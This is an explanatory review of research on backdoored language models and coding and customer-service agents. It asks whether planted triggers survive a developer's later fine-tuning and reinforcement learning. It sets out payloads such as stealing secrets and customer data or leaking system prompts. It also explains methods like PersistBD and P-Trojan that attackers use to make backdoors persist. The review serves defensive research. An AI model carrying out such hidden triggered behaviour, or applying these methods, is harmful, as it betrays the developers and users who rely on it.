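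The results don't show that larger models hold on to backdoors better, since the 7B model kept the most and the 3B and 30B models were about equal. With 100 test cases, a measured 7% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%, so the difference between 7% and 8% is well within sampling error. The 7B model's 20% probably reflects a real difference between these particular models, but it could still be an accident of one training run, because the researchers fixed the random seed when fine-tuning the two smaller models.

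These figures were much higher in an earlier version of the same experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues divided the data less strictly, so that the attacker, the developer and the final test could share some tasks. After SFT, the backdoor had a 40% ASR in the 7B model instead of 20%, and 49% in the 3B model instead of 8%. Only two complete records in the developer's set of 5,000 also appeared in the attacker's planting data, so shared tasks with different records may account for more of the gap than duplicate records do. Small differences in the planting data may also contribute. The experiment does not separate these causes, and a developer should probably not assume that 7% or 20% would carry over to another project.

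### The backdoor also damaged the largest model

Zhan and colleagues tested how well each model did its ordinary job on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The original 30B model solved 101. After the researchers planted the backdoor, it solved 20. The developer's training did not restore the lost ability, and the model solved 16 problems after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 14 after reinforcement learning (RL).

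A developer who compared the 30B model's scores with the published scores of the original would have seen at once that something was wrong, so an attacker would have struggled to pass it off as the original. The result is still evidence about how a backdoor behaves under further training.

The smaller models would have looked acceptable to the developer. The original 7B model solved none of the 300 problems, the backdoored one solved 4.3%, and after the developer's SFT and RL it solved 9.0%. The data used to plant the backdoor included normal examples of an agent at work, so it in effect gave the model some useful training too.

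### Why reinforcement learning left the rest in place

After SFT had weakened the backdoor, 150 steps of RL changed the ASR by at most one percentage point in the main test. This fits the explanation above, because the clean tasks contained no trigger and the scoring could not penalise a command that the agent never issued. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, was also a hundredth of the rate used in SFT, so the RL stage would be expected to leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged, including the backdoor.

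Zhan and colleagues also report that RL sometimes increased attack success, but the evidence from the main version of the experiment is thin. The clearest case is the 30B model with the trigger at the earliest point, where the rate rose from 6 to 12 cases in 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the earlier, less strictly divided version, the rate for the 7B model rose from 51% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues leave open what caused these increases and whether they are reproducible. One possibility is that RL makes the model better at using tools, so it issues the malicious command more reliably. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggested that a more capable model might insert flaws more often.

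Boisvert and colleagues got a similar result for RL on a different kind of agent. They used τ-Bench, a test in which an agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline by calling tools such as an order database. Their backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model initially sent customer data to the attacker in 99.7% of triggered tasks. They then trained it with RL on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing the customer's request.

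| | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

Training made the agent about ten points better at its job but left the backdoor intact. Rewarding completed tasks would not reliably discourage this payload even if the trigger appeared during training, because the agent can send the data away and still finish the customer's request.

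### Does more clean training finish the job?

In the 7B model, longer fine-tuning reduced the remaining ASR only slightly. Zhan and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning on the same 5,000 records for another 3,100 updates, which doubled the length of training, and the ASR fell from 20% to 17%. A further 800 updates on the same records brought it to 16%.

Fine-tuning on new data worked much better. After 3,100 updates on 4,871 records the model had not seen before, its attack success rate fell from 17% to 2%.

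By its tenth pass through the same records, a model has probably learned most of what they contain, so each update is small and leaves the backdoor in place. Fresh records may help so much because they give the model something new to learn, which moves the weights again. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the runs differed in other ways. The fresh records came from attempts in which the agent had failed to fix the problem, whereas the originals were all successes. The runs also differed in length, 800 updates against 3,100. Zhan and colleagues point out both differences and add that the comparison doesn't show whether the model stayed good at its job after learning from failed attempts.

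Even the best of these runs ended at 2 cases in 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. By then the model had received roughly 9,000 updates of clean SFT, three times as many as planned.

### Agents whose backdoors hardly faded

Boisvert and colleagues got the opposite result in experiments on compromised base models. They planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by training on heavily poisoned records of the τ-Bench shop. The payload was a tool call that sends the user's personal details to an outside server. To simulate an unsuspecting airline that wants a customer-service agent, they then fine-tuned the models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Each set contained 70 airline conversations, and the rest were general examples of tool use.

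The attack success rate stayed above 90% even after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks improved at first. The researchers also fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on the 7B model with 500 and then 1,000 clean examples, and the attack still succeeded every time. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so they still contain the planted behaviour, and clean data does not train the adapter to counteract it.

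In the second setting, WebArena, the agent operates a web browser, and the trigger was text hidden in a web page. The developer fine-tuned the model on data from the same source the attacker had poisoned, with every malicious example removed. Boisvert and colleagues regard this as a strong defence because it retrains the model on the same kind of situation in which it learned to misbehave. After this fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 100%.

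It's not obvious why these backdoors survived so well when those in the coding agents mostly faded. Part of the reason is probably that the τ-Bench training changed the weights less and so erased less. The developer's learning rate was a tenth of the attacker's, and two passes through 5,000 examples came to only about 300 updates. Zhan and colleagues' developer used the same learning rate as the attacker and made 3,000 updates, three times as many as the attacker had made. This explanation is weaker for WebArena, where Boisvert and colleagues describe similar settings for all their training runs.

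Differences in scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Boisvert and colleagues score whole tasks rather than single responses, so the agent may have many chances to misbehave after it reads the trigger. An agent with an independent 20% chance of misbehaving at each of ten steps would misbehave at least once in 89% of tasks. Real steps are not independent, and no study has scored the same model both ways, but a 20% rate per response in one experiment and a 90% rate per task in the other could reflect backdoors of fairly similar strength.

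The result for the 3B model is hard to interpret. In a separate test on airline tasks, before any clean training, the backdoor planted in the shop setting worked 98% of the time in the 7B model but only 55% of the time in the 3B model. If the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in the 3B model after clean training, then either that training strengthened it or the two tests are not comparable. The two figures for the 7B model are consistent with clean training having little effect on the backdoor.

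### A backdoor triggered by the length of the input

In the experiments so far, the clean training mostly resembled the task the backdoor was meant for. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the developer fine-tunes the model on an unrelated task.

Wen and colleagues used an unusual trigger, the length of the input rather than a word or phrase. A language model has to track each token's position, and they trained models to misbehave once the input passed a certain length. In the version they used for this test, the model reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company writes for its product. Before any clean training, the model leaked the prompt on all test inputs at least three tokens over the threshold, including prompts it had never seen.

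The researchers planted this backdoor with a set of programming questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic. Afterward, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 40%. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base model, so testing it on the new task would not have alerted the developer to the backdoor. The model's name and the amount of news training are not given in the description of this experiment, so the 40% is hard to compare with results from the other studies.

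The trigger also complicates the comparison because long inputs, unlike a secret phrase, will turn up in a developer's data. Some of the news stories may have been over the length threshold, and each of those would have taught the model to respond normally to an input that should have set off the backdoor. If so, two-fifths of the attacks succeeded even though some of the developer's data trained the model against the backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested a related effect while planting a backdoor, by mixing in ordinary examples that met the length condition but had correct answers. With 100 such examples, a backdoor set to activate above a threshold still worked 94.9% of the time, while one that needed an exact length worked 78.1% of the time.

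### Backdoors planted before the model was finished

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor planted through pretraining data survives the developer's own later training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned data. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one.

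One study tested four payloads: producing useless output (a form of denial of service), shifting the model's stated beliefs, complying with harmful requests, and revealing the prompt. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four still had a measurable effect after chatbot training. Denial of service was still measurable when only 0.001% was poisoned. "Measurable" means only that the poisoned models differed detectably from clean ones, which could be anything from a slight tendency to a reliable attack.

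In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents can be enough to backdoor a model. Zhan and colleagues list this work among the studies in which clean fine-tuning reduces attack success, whereas *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites it, along with Zhang and Rando's study, as showing that planted behaviours survive SFT and DPO. Both can be true if the training lowers the success rate without bringing it to zero, as also happened in the coding agents.

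These studies tested only the kind of SFT and DPO that a model's maker does before release. A developer who downloads the chatbot and fine-tunes it for a new purpose would put the already weakened backdoor through another round of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also notes that both studies looked at what chatbots write and did not test actions such as running a command.

### The studies side by side

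| Study | Model and payload | Clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | GPT-Neo-2.7B, attacker's label in text classification | Ordinary text, about 500 steps | 97% | 6%, 13% or 37%, depending on the text |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Flawed code | Safety training by RL | Active | Still active, slightly higher in one configuration |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen coder models (3B, 7B, 30B), theft of secrets | SFT, 3,000 updates | 100% | 8%, 20%, 7% |
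| Zhan and colleagues | The same models after SFT | RL, 150 steps | 8%, 20%, 7% | 7%, 20%, 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The 7B model after SFT | 3,100 more updates on the same data | 20% | 17% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The 7B model after the longer SFT | 3,100 updates on fresh data | 17% | 2% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B), theft of customer data | SFT on 1,000 to 5,000 examples | 98% for 7B and 55% for 3B, in a separate test | Above 90% |
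| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, same payload | LoRA adapter, 500 or 1,000 examples | 98%, in a separate test | 100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, same payload | RL, three passes over 200 tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B, theft of the user's goal | SFT on thousands of examples | 100% | 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | Model not named, leak of the system prompt | SFT on news classification, amount not stated | Up to 100% | About 40% |
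| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 600 million to 7 billion parameters, four payloads | SFT and DPO | No single rate | Three of four payloads still measurable |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, backdoors from a small number of documents | Later clean training | No single rate | Cited for both decline and survival |

The percentages in the last two columns come from different tests. They are safest to compare within a row.

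### What a success rate of 7% means

Even if a backdoor fails 93% of the time after fine-tuning, it is more likely to work at least once with repeated attempts, as in the e-mail example. A developer who looked only at the failure rate might reasonably think fine-tuning had dealt with it. If each attempt works independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

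| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 149 |
| 7% | 10 | 42 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 40% | 2 | 6 |

An attacker risks very little if an attempt fails. The agent ignores the strange comment and carries on with its work, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

However, the attempts may not be independent. Zhan and colleagues measured the 7% with the model always choosing its most likely next token, so the same input gives the same output every time. The 7% is therefore the share of situations in which the backdoor works. In the other 93%, an attacker who repeats the same attempt will fail again and has to change something, such as the file that holds the trigger or when the agent reads it. Many deployed products add some randomness to the choice of words, which would make simple repetition more useful.

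The failures may also share a cause. If one company's instructions to its agent happen to suppress the payload completely, no number of attempts would succeed against that company, even with an average success rate of 7% across all companies.

These complications matter much less to an attacker who doesn't care which victim is hit. If the trigger is a single comment in one file of a popular code library, and 1,000 agents working for different people read it, a 7% rate means about 70 thefts. Given the measurement uncertainty, the figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 140. A 2% rate would still mean about 20.

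An attacker who wants to steal one particular firm's secrets, and expects the firm's agent to read the trigger only once, is much less likely to succeed if the trigger works 7% of the time than if it works 100% of the time. The developer's fine-tuning has removed most of the threat from that attacker, although the developer would have no way of knowing this.

### What nobody has tested

The largest model in these persistence experiments has 30 billion parameters, and planting the backdoor damaged it more than any of the others. Boisvert and colleagues planted their backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Mada did so in models of up to 120 billion, but neither reports clean fine-tuning of those larger models. It is therefore unknown whether a very large model would lose a backdoor more slowly. A larger model has more room to keep an old behaviour alongside a new one,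 and may need less change to learn a new task, but Zhan and colleagues found no trend across the three sizes they tested.

The longest clean training was roughly 9,000 updates on the 7B coding model, and the longest RL run in Zhan and colleagues' study was 150 steps. Commercial developers may do far more of both. Zhan and colleagues list longer training, different data and other training methods as open questions, and their study covers only one payload and one kind of agent software. Several key figures come from very few training runs, so nobody yet knows how much of the spread between 7% and 49% is due to chance.

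The recent agent studies also don't test continued pretraining, which Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 before any fine-tuning. In the closest experiment, Kandpal and colleagues removed a backdoor by training on plain text for about 500 steps, but the backdoor had a one-word trigger and was in a small model that predates agents. If the result also held for agents, companies that continue pretraining would be considerably safer than those that go straight to fine-tuning. This would be fairly simple to test.

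## What decides whether a backdoor survives, and can an attacker arrange it?

A developer's clean data contains no triggered inputs, so it doesn't directly teach the model to stop producing the payload. If a backdoor fades during clean fine-tuning, that is a side effect of updates made for other purposes. How much it fades depends on how firmly the model learned the backdoor and whether the updates happen to weaken it. An attacker who controls the model before release can influence both. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to do so. Some of their backdoors survived almost completely, while others damaged the model badly enough for a user to notice.

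### Why clean data need not erase a backdoor

Fine-tuning corrects a backdoor directly only if the trigger turns up in the developer's data alongside normal answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, using BERT, an older language model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), from which a small added classifier picks a label. They grouped possible trigger words by their similarity to the words in the developer's data and tested a few from each group after fine-tuning. Words that occurred in the data made much weaker triggers, with an average ASR below 20% on a spam-detection task. The less a word resembled anything in the data, the higher and steadier its ASR was.

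An attacker who picks a rare trigger therefore avoids direct correction, but fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs. In the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues backdoored, a triggered input was an ordinary half-finished task with one extra comment. An update that makes the normal next command more likely in such tasks will probably make it somewhat more likely when the comment is present too. Thousands of these updates could easily reduce the attack success rate from 100% to the 7% to 20% that remained after supervised fine-tuning.

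### One step of clean training

Zhan and colleagues put this in mathematical form. They start from the backdoor loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the payload when it sees the trigger:

- backdoor loss: L_bd = the average of −log π(a* | x ⊕ δ)

Here π(a* | x ⊕ δ) is the probability the model assigns to the payload on a triggered input. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the payload and about 0.69 if the probability is 50%. The clean loss L_cl is the same kind of quantity, computed on the developer's own examples, and fine-tuning is meant to lower it.

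Each loss has a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and G_cl is the gradient of the clean loss. One step of clean training moves the weights a little way against G_cl, from θ to θ − ηG_cl, where η is the learning rate (the size of the step).

To find out what this does to the backdoor, take the weights one at a time. Weight number i changes by −η times its entry in G_cl. The backdoor loss changes by that amount times the weight's entry in G_bd. Adding this up over all the weights gives

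- change in L_bd ≈ −η (G_bd · G_cl)

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, the clean gradient is (2, −1), the backdoor gradient is (1, 3) and the learning rate is 0.01. A gradient step on the clean loss changes the first weight by −0.02 and the second by +0.01. The backdoor loss then changes by 1 × (−0.02) + 3 × 0.01 = +0.01, so the backdoor is slightly weaker. The formula gives the same result, since the inner product is 2 − 3 = −1 and −0.01 × (−1) = +0.01.

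If the inner product is negative, the clean step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If it is positive, the developer's clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though the training data contains no triggers. In the extreme case, the backdoor stays dormant until somebody fine-tunes the model.

The learning rate also appears in the formula, and the experiments fit that. The RL stage in Zhan and colleagues' study used a much smaller learning rate and hardly changed the backdoor. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that their BERT backdoors faded markedly as the developer's learning rate went up.

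### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues turn the formula into two measurements of a released model. The first, strength, is where the backdoor loss starts:

- strength: S = −log(L_bd + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents the computer from taking the logarithm of zero. A higher S means a lower loss. The second measurement, compatibility, is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient:

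- compatibility: C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

One clean training step changes the backdoor loss by about −η‖G_bd‖C, where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. A positive C therefore means that clean training at first helps the backdoor.

In the ordinary backdoored version of Zhan and colleagues' 7B coding model, S was 10.9, so the backdoor loss was about 0.0000185 (e^(−10.9)) if ε is negligible. After they strengthened the backdoor, S was 14.3 and the loss was about 0.0000006, roughly a thirtieth as large (e^3.4 ≈ 30). Accounting for ε would not change this ratio much. The strengthened 30B model reached S = 16.1, which is possible only if ε is below about 0.0000001. If ε was the same for both models, the true ratio for the 7B model is at most about 36.

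The usual test does not detect this thirtyfold change. At a loss of 0.0000185, the model already gives the payload a probability of about 99.998%, and the ordinary version produced it in 100 of 100 triggered tests, so the ASR at release could not rise. Someone who compared the two models' success rates before fine-tuning would have thought them equally well backdoored.

This difference would matter later because, when a model is nearly certain of an answer, the gradient of its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss. A steady push from clean training therefore raises the backdoor loss by a roughly constant percentage per step. Suppose, for illustration, that clean training multiplies the loss by ten every 500 updates. Starting from 0.0000185, the loss reaches 0.7, where the payload has about a 50% chance, after roughly 2,300 updates. Starting from 0.0000006, it takes about 3,000 updates,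 the length of the developer's SFT in this study. On this rough picture, S measures how much clean training the backdoor can withstand before it starts to fail.

In the same model, compatibility went from −0.079, where a training step on clean data raises the backdoor loss, to +0.016, where it lowers that loss slightly. The second value is about a fifth the size of the first. Converting these values into changes in the loss would also require the length of the backdoor gradient, which Zhan and colleagues don't give.

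### What the sweep showed, and what one step can't

To check that these two quantities matter after thousands of updates, Zhan and colleagues made many versions of one backdoored model, measured S and C for each, and put every version through the same clean SFT at least twice. They then compared versions that differed in one quantity and were nearly equal in the other.

With compatibility close to zero, the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning rose with strength, from 23% in the weakest versions to 95% in the strongest. With strength nearly constant, the success rate generally rose with compatibility too, but less regularly, so strength is the better supported factor.

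The percentages are probably higher than a realistic attack would achieve. For these runs, the researchers used their earlier, less strictly divided data, on which even unstrengthened backdoors survived better. They also measured compatibility with the developer's own training data, which the attacker in their threat model never sees.

A more basic limit is that the formula describes only one small step from one starting point. Both gradients change after that step, and after 3,000 steps they may bear little relation to those measured at release. The formula also drops terms that depend on the square of the step size, and these can add up. Most developers use training methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, so a real update doesn't run exactly along the clean gradient. Zhan and colleagues say the approximation doesn't predict the effects of RL.

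Their own results show these limits. The strengthened 7B model had positive compatibility, so the first clean step should have reinforced its backdoor, but the backdoor still eroded over the full course of SFT. The attacker's data gave a slightly different clean gradient than the developer's, and the gradients must also have changed during training.

Strength and compatibility also don't predict which of two models will keep more of its backdoor after SFT. The strengthened 30B model scored higher than the strengthened 7B model on both strength (16.1 against 14.3) and compatibility (+0.024 against +0.016), yet it kept half as much ASR. Some other property of the models matters, and nobody has identified it.

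### Attackers who know roughly what the developer will do

Kurita, Michel and Neubig had noticed the role of the inner product several years earlier. Their paper, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), gives the same first-order formula for the first step of fine-tuning. They looked for backdoored weights at which the two gradients didn't oppose each other, and also changed the model's internal representations of the trigger words. They attacked BERT, and the developer then fine-tuned all of its weights to judge whether film reviews were positive. The attacker wanted the model to classify negative reviews containing a trigger word as positive.

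Kurita and colleagues tried this with the developer's own data and with three substitutes: film reviews from IMDb, business reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon. They compared it with plain poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model on triggered examples. They repeated the test with a developer who trained more aggressively, using a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning, usual training | Full method, usual training | Plain poisoning, aggressive training | Full method, aggressive training |
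|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 100% | 100% | 39.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 14.5% | 100% | 10.3% | 52.8% |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 25.5% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 14.7% | 55.8% |

The percentages are the share of negative reviews that the model labeled positive when the trigger was added. A model without a backdoor mislabeled 4.2% of negative reviews after the usual training and 6.3% after the aggressive training.

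Under the usual training, plain poisoning did just as well in three of the four rows, so the extra effort was mostly unnecessary. The method helped under aggressive training, where it kept at least half of its effect in every row. The inner product's contribution is less clear. When Kurita and colleagues kept the inner product but dropped the change to the trigger words, the rate under aggressive training was 14.3% with Yelp data and 10.3% with Amazon data, both lower than with plain poisoning, so both parts seem to have been necessary.

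The full method also did less damage to accuracy on ordinary reviews. With IMDb data, the model scored 92.2% after the full method and 83.1% after plain poisoning, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. A developer who knew roughly what BERT should score would have been suspicious only of the plainly poisoned model.

The attack worked poorly on spam detection. With the developer's own data, the full method got 57.8% of triggered spam past the filter with almost no loss of ordinary performance. With a different collection of spam, it got 60.5% past, but the filter's score on ordinary e-mail fell from 99.0 to 68.8. This score is an average over the two classes that balances missed cases against false alarms. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam in this collection is so obviously spam that one odd word can't easily change the filter's decision.

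They also showed that ordinary names can serve as triggers. When they used the names of five technology companies, the model classified every negative review that mentioned one of them as positive, and its accuracy on the rest was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its own ratings in other people's software.

### Attackers who don't know the task

Kurita and colleagues' attacker had to guess that the developer would use the model to classify reviews. In 2021, several groups tried to remove the need for this guess. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) was one such attempt. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues developed a particularly simple version, which they called NeuBA.

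In BERT's usual set-up, the model turns a text into a vector, and the developer's classifier receives only that vector. NeuBA makes the model produce one fixed vector whenever a certain trigger is in the text, whatever else the text contains. Any classifier the developer trains therefore receives the same vector for all texts with the trigger and has to give them the same label.

The attacker doesn't know which label a trigger will produce. That depends on the random initial weights of the developer's classifier, so the same trigger may produce the label "spam" in one company's filter and "not spam" in another's. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore planted six triggers with vectors far apart, hoping that at least one would produce each label. An attacker would then have to test the finished product to find out which label each trigger produces.

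After the developer fine-tuned the whole model, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 91.9% and 100% on three text tasks, and 100% on three image tasks with two image models. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Zhang, Xiao and colleagues ran the fine-tuning five times and reported the best result for each label. All six tasks had only two possible labels. If a task had more labels than the attacker had triggers, the attacker could not target some of them. Even with two labels, all six triggers produced the same label in two of the three image tasks for one type of image model.

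In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) corrupted BERT's processing of any text that contained a trigger, so that models built on it would tend to get such texts wrong, but with no control over which label they gave. They tested the attack on ten tasks, including eight text classification tasks, question answering, and picking out names of people and places.

| Task | Clean model, triggered text | Backdoored model, triggered text |
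|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.2 | 51.3 |
| Whether one sentence answers a question | 90.1 | 50.5 |
| Finding names | 88.0 | 40.9 |
| Question answering | 75.0 | 60.9 |

On the first two tasks, which each have two possible answers, the backdoored model did about as well as random guessing. Performance fell least on question answering. On ordinary text, most of the ten scores were within 1% of the clean model's, and the worst was 7.7% lower. This backdoor would let an attacker sabotage a content filter but not produce a particular output.

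In one version of *BadPre*, Chen and colleagues taught BERT to replace words with their opposites after a trigger, instead of with random words. The downstream models were almost unaffected, with scores on triggered text at most about 4% lower. They think this is because opposites fit the same sentences ("the film was good", "the film was bad"), so a model that confuses them still represents the text in much the same way. A backdoor can work in the base model but fail to carry over if it changes something the derivative doesn't use.

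These results are weak evidence about today's chatbots and agents. A classifier bases its output on one vector, so an attacker needs to control only that vector. A model that writes text or issues commands produces its output word by word as the context changes, so no single vector determines the payload. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested only classification and suggested studying chatbots next.

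### P-Trojan and its baselines

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, applied the gradient idea to models that generate text. Their method, P-Trojan, changes the trigger as well as the model. It selects a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of an ordinary task. When the developer trains the model on that task, the updates should also preserve the backdoor.

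Researchers backdoored three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to reply with a refusal when a film review contained a trigger. They then simulated a developer who fine-tunes in two rounds, first on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems. The second round included some clean film reviews so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier task.

For comparison, Cui and colleagues put three other backdoors through the same training. The first used rare words as the trigger. The second used a trigger chosen to produce the payload as reliably as possible at release, without regard to later training. The third used BadEdit, an existing method that edits the weights directly. The table gives the ASR for the two larger models.

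| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B at release | Qwen2.5-1.5B after both rounds | Llama 3.2-1B at release | Llama 3.2-1B after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 46% | 0% | 87% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen for release only | 100% | 17% | 100% | 29% |
| BadEdit | 53% | 52% | 49% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the smallest model, P-Trojan kept 99% of its effect. Cui and colleagues say earlier methods lose 50% to 70% of their effect, but their detailed results vary more widely. In these two models, the methods that used an ordinary trigger lost 71% or more. BadEdit lost almost nothing, but it was weak from the start. A backdoor that keeps working half the time may be more useful to an attacker than one that works perfectly at first and then stops working.

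The 100% ASR depends heavily on the film reviews mixed into the second round. When Cui and colleagues left them out for the Qwen model, P-Trojan's ASR fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell to 81%. With the reviews included, the ASR was 100% and the accuracy 88%. Freezing part of the model to protect earlier skills also kept the ASR at 100%. So the backdoor survives best when the developer takes care to preserve the skill it is tied to, and a developer who doesn't care about that skill would weaken the backdoor by accident.

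Other variations made less difference. The ASR ended at 98% when the developer trained on programming and mathematics before film reviews, and it stayed at 100% when the developer moved on to a finer version of the same task, with five grades of sentiment instead of two. Cui and colleagues also tied a backdoor to mathematics problems instead of reviews, and it survived both rounds completely.

Cui and colleagues consider the first round a hard test because the developer retrains the model on the task the backdoor targets. It may equally be an easy one, because the attacker chose the trigger to suit that task's gradient, using the same public collection of reviews as the developer, and so had predicted the developer's data almost perfectly.

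The gradient measurements suggest that a backdoor survives better when the two gradients are more similar. For the rare-word trigger, the similarity was 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ASR fell from 100% to 70% after the first round on the smallest model. For P-Trojan, the similarity was 0.60 and the ASR stayed at 100%. The rare-word result seems to conflict with the first-order formula, under which a positive value should mean that clean training helps the backdoor. But Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the output of the model's last layer, not over all the weights, so their numbers needn't have the same sign as C. Their mathematical guarantee also contains a term that grows with the square of the total change in the weights, so the guarantee will eventually stop holding if a developer trains for long enough.

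The 1.5B model with P-Trojan also did worse at ordinary tasks. After both rounds, it solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor and about 54% or 55% for models backdoored with the other three methods. A developer who had fine-tuned several base models for the same purpose would probably have chosen a different one.

### PersistBD

Zhan and colleagues' method, PersistBD, further trains an already backdoored model before release. It aims to raise strength and compatibility together while keeping the same trigger. The attacker estimates the direction of clean training from similar records of agents working on different tasks.

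| Model | S, before and after | C, before and after | ASR after SFT, ordinary backdoor | ASR after SFT, strengthened | ASR after SFT and RL, strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5, 11.5 | −0.121, +0.001 | 8% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 10.9, 14.3 | −0.079, +0.016 | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 10.0, 16.1 | −0.135, +0.024 | 7% | 37% | 36% |

All three increases are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 test cases each. RL again changed almost nothing. The increase in the 7B model matters a great deal to an attacker with one intended victim, because a trigger the agent reads only once now works about three times in four instead of one in five.

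The gains were smaller when the trigger came at the start of the agent's work. The attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning rose from 2% to 34% in the 7B model, but only from 0% to 1% in the 3B model. The backdoor seems to work better once the agent has already done some work. This offers little protection, since an agent usually reads many files before it finishes.

Zhan and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the part that raises strength, S fell to 5.5 and only 5% of the ASR survived SFT, which is worse than doing nothing. Without the part that raises compatibility, the model produced the payload on 99% of ordinary inputs before fine-tuning, then lost it completely within the first pass through the developer's data. Removing the part that protects the model's ordinary behaviour had the same effect, except that the payload appeared on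 87% of ordinary inputs.

These failures fit the account of why fine-tuning on clean data usually leaves a backdoor in place. If the payload also appears on ordinary inputs, every clean training example corrects it, and the backdoor disappears quickly. A backdoor that stays hidden on ordinary inputs is harder to notice and, for the same reason, harder for fine-tuning to remove. Zhan and colleagues caution that compatibility was negative in both failed versions and could have contributed to the loss of the backdoor.

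PersistBD's inventors compared it with P-Trojan on their 7B agent, using the less strictly divided data. After SFT, the ordinary backdoor had a 40% ASR, P-Trojan 52% and PersistBD 80%. The two methods together reached 100%. P-Trojan's gain over the ordinary backdoor, 12 cases in 100, was much smaller than in its own inventors' tests and could be partly luck. PersistBD's inventors were also testing their own method, and they haven't repeated the comparison on the stricter data.

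Nobody has tested whether more clean training removes a strengthened backdoor. The longer SFT on fresh data that reduced the ASR to 2% was run on the ordinary 7B backdoor. If strength does measure how much training a backdoor can withstand, the strengthened version should eventually fade too, but after more training.

### What it costs the attacker

The attacker needs to know something about the developer's work. In PersistBD, the attacker knows what kind of agent the developer will build and has records from the same public collection the developer uses. How closely the attacker's data matches the developer's matters. In the earlier version of the experiment, 470 of the attacker's ordinary records also appeared in the developer's training data, and the strengthened 3B model kept a 74% ASR after SFT. When the attacker and the developer shared no tasks, it kept 21%. The 7B model was much less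 sensitive, keeping 80% in one version and 74% in the other. Other differences between the two versions may have contributed, but an attacker who guesses wrong about the developer's plans probably loses much of the benefit.

An attacker can often guess what kind of data developers will train on. Many fine-tune on public data or data that resembles it, and base models often have an obvious use. Anyone who downloads a model advertised for coding will probably train it on code.

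Damage to the model is a more serious problem for the attacker. Out of 300 software problems, the 30B model solved 101 without a backdoor, 20 with the ordinary backdoor and 16 with the strengthened one. Zhan and colleagues say that strengthening causes no measurable loss of ability after the developer's training. Their figures support this, but they compare the strengthened model with one that the ordinary backdoor had already badly damaged. They haven't shown a strengthened backdoor in a large model that still works well. Of the three models, only the 30B was good at the task before the backdoor was added, so it is the one that resembles a base model people would want.

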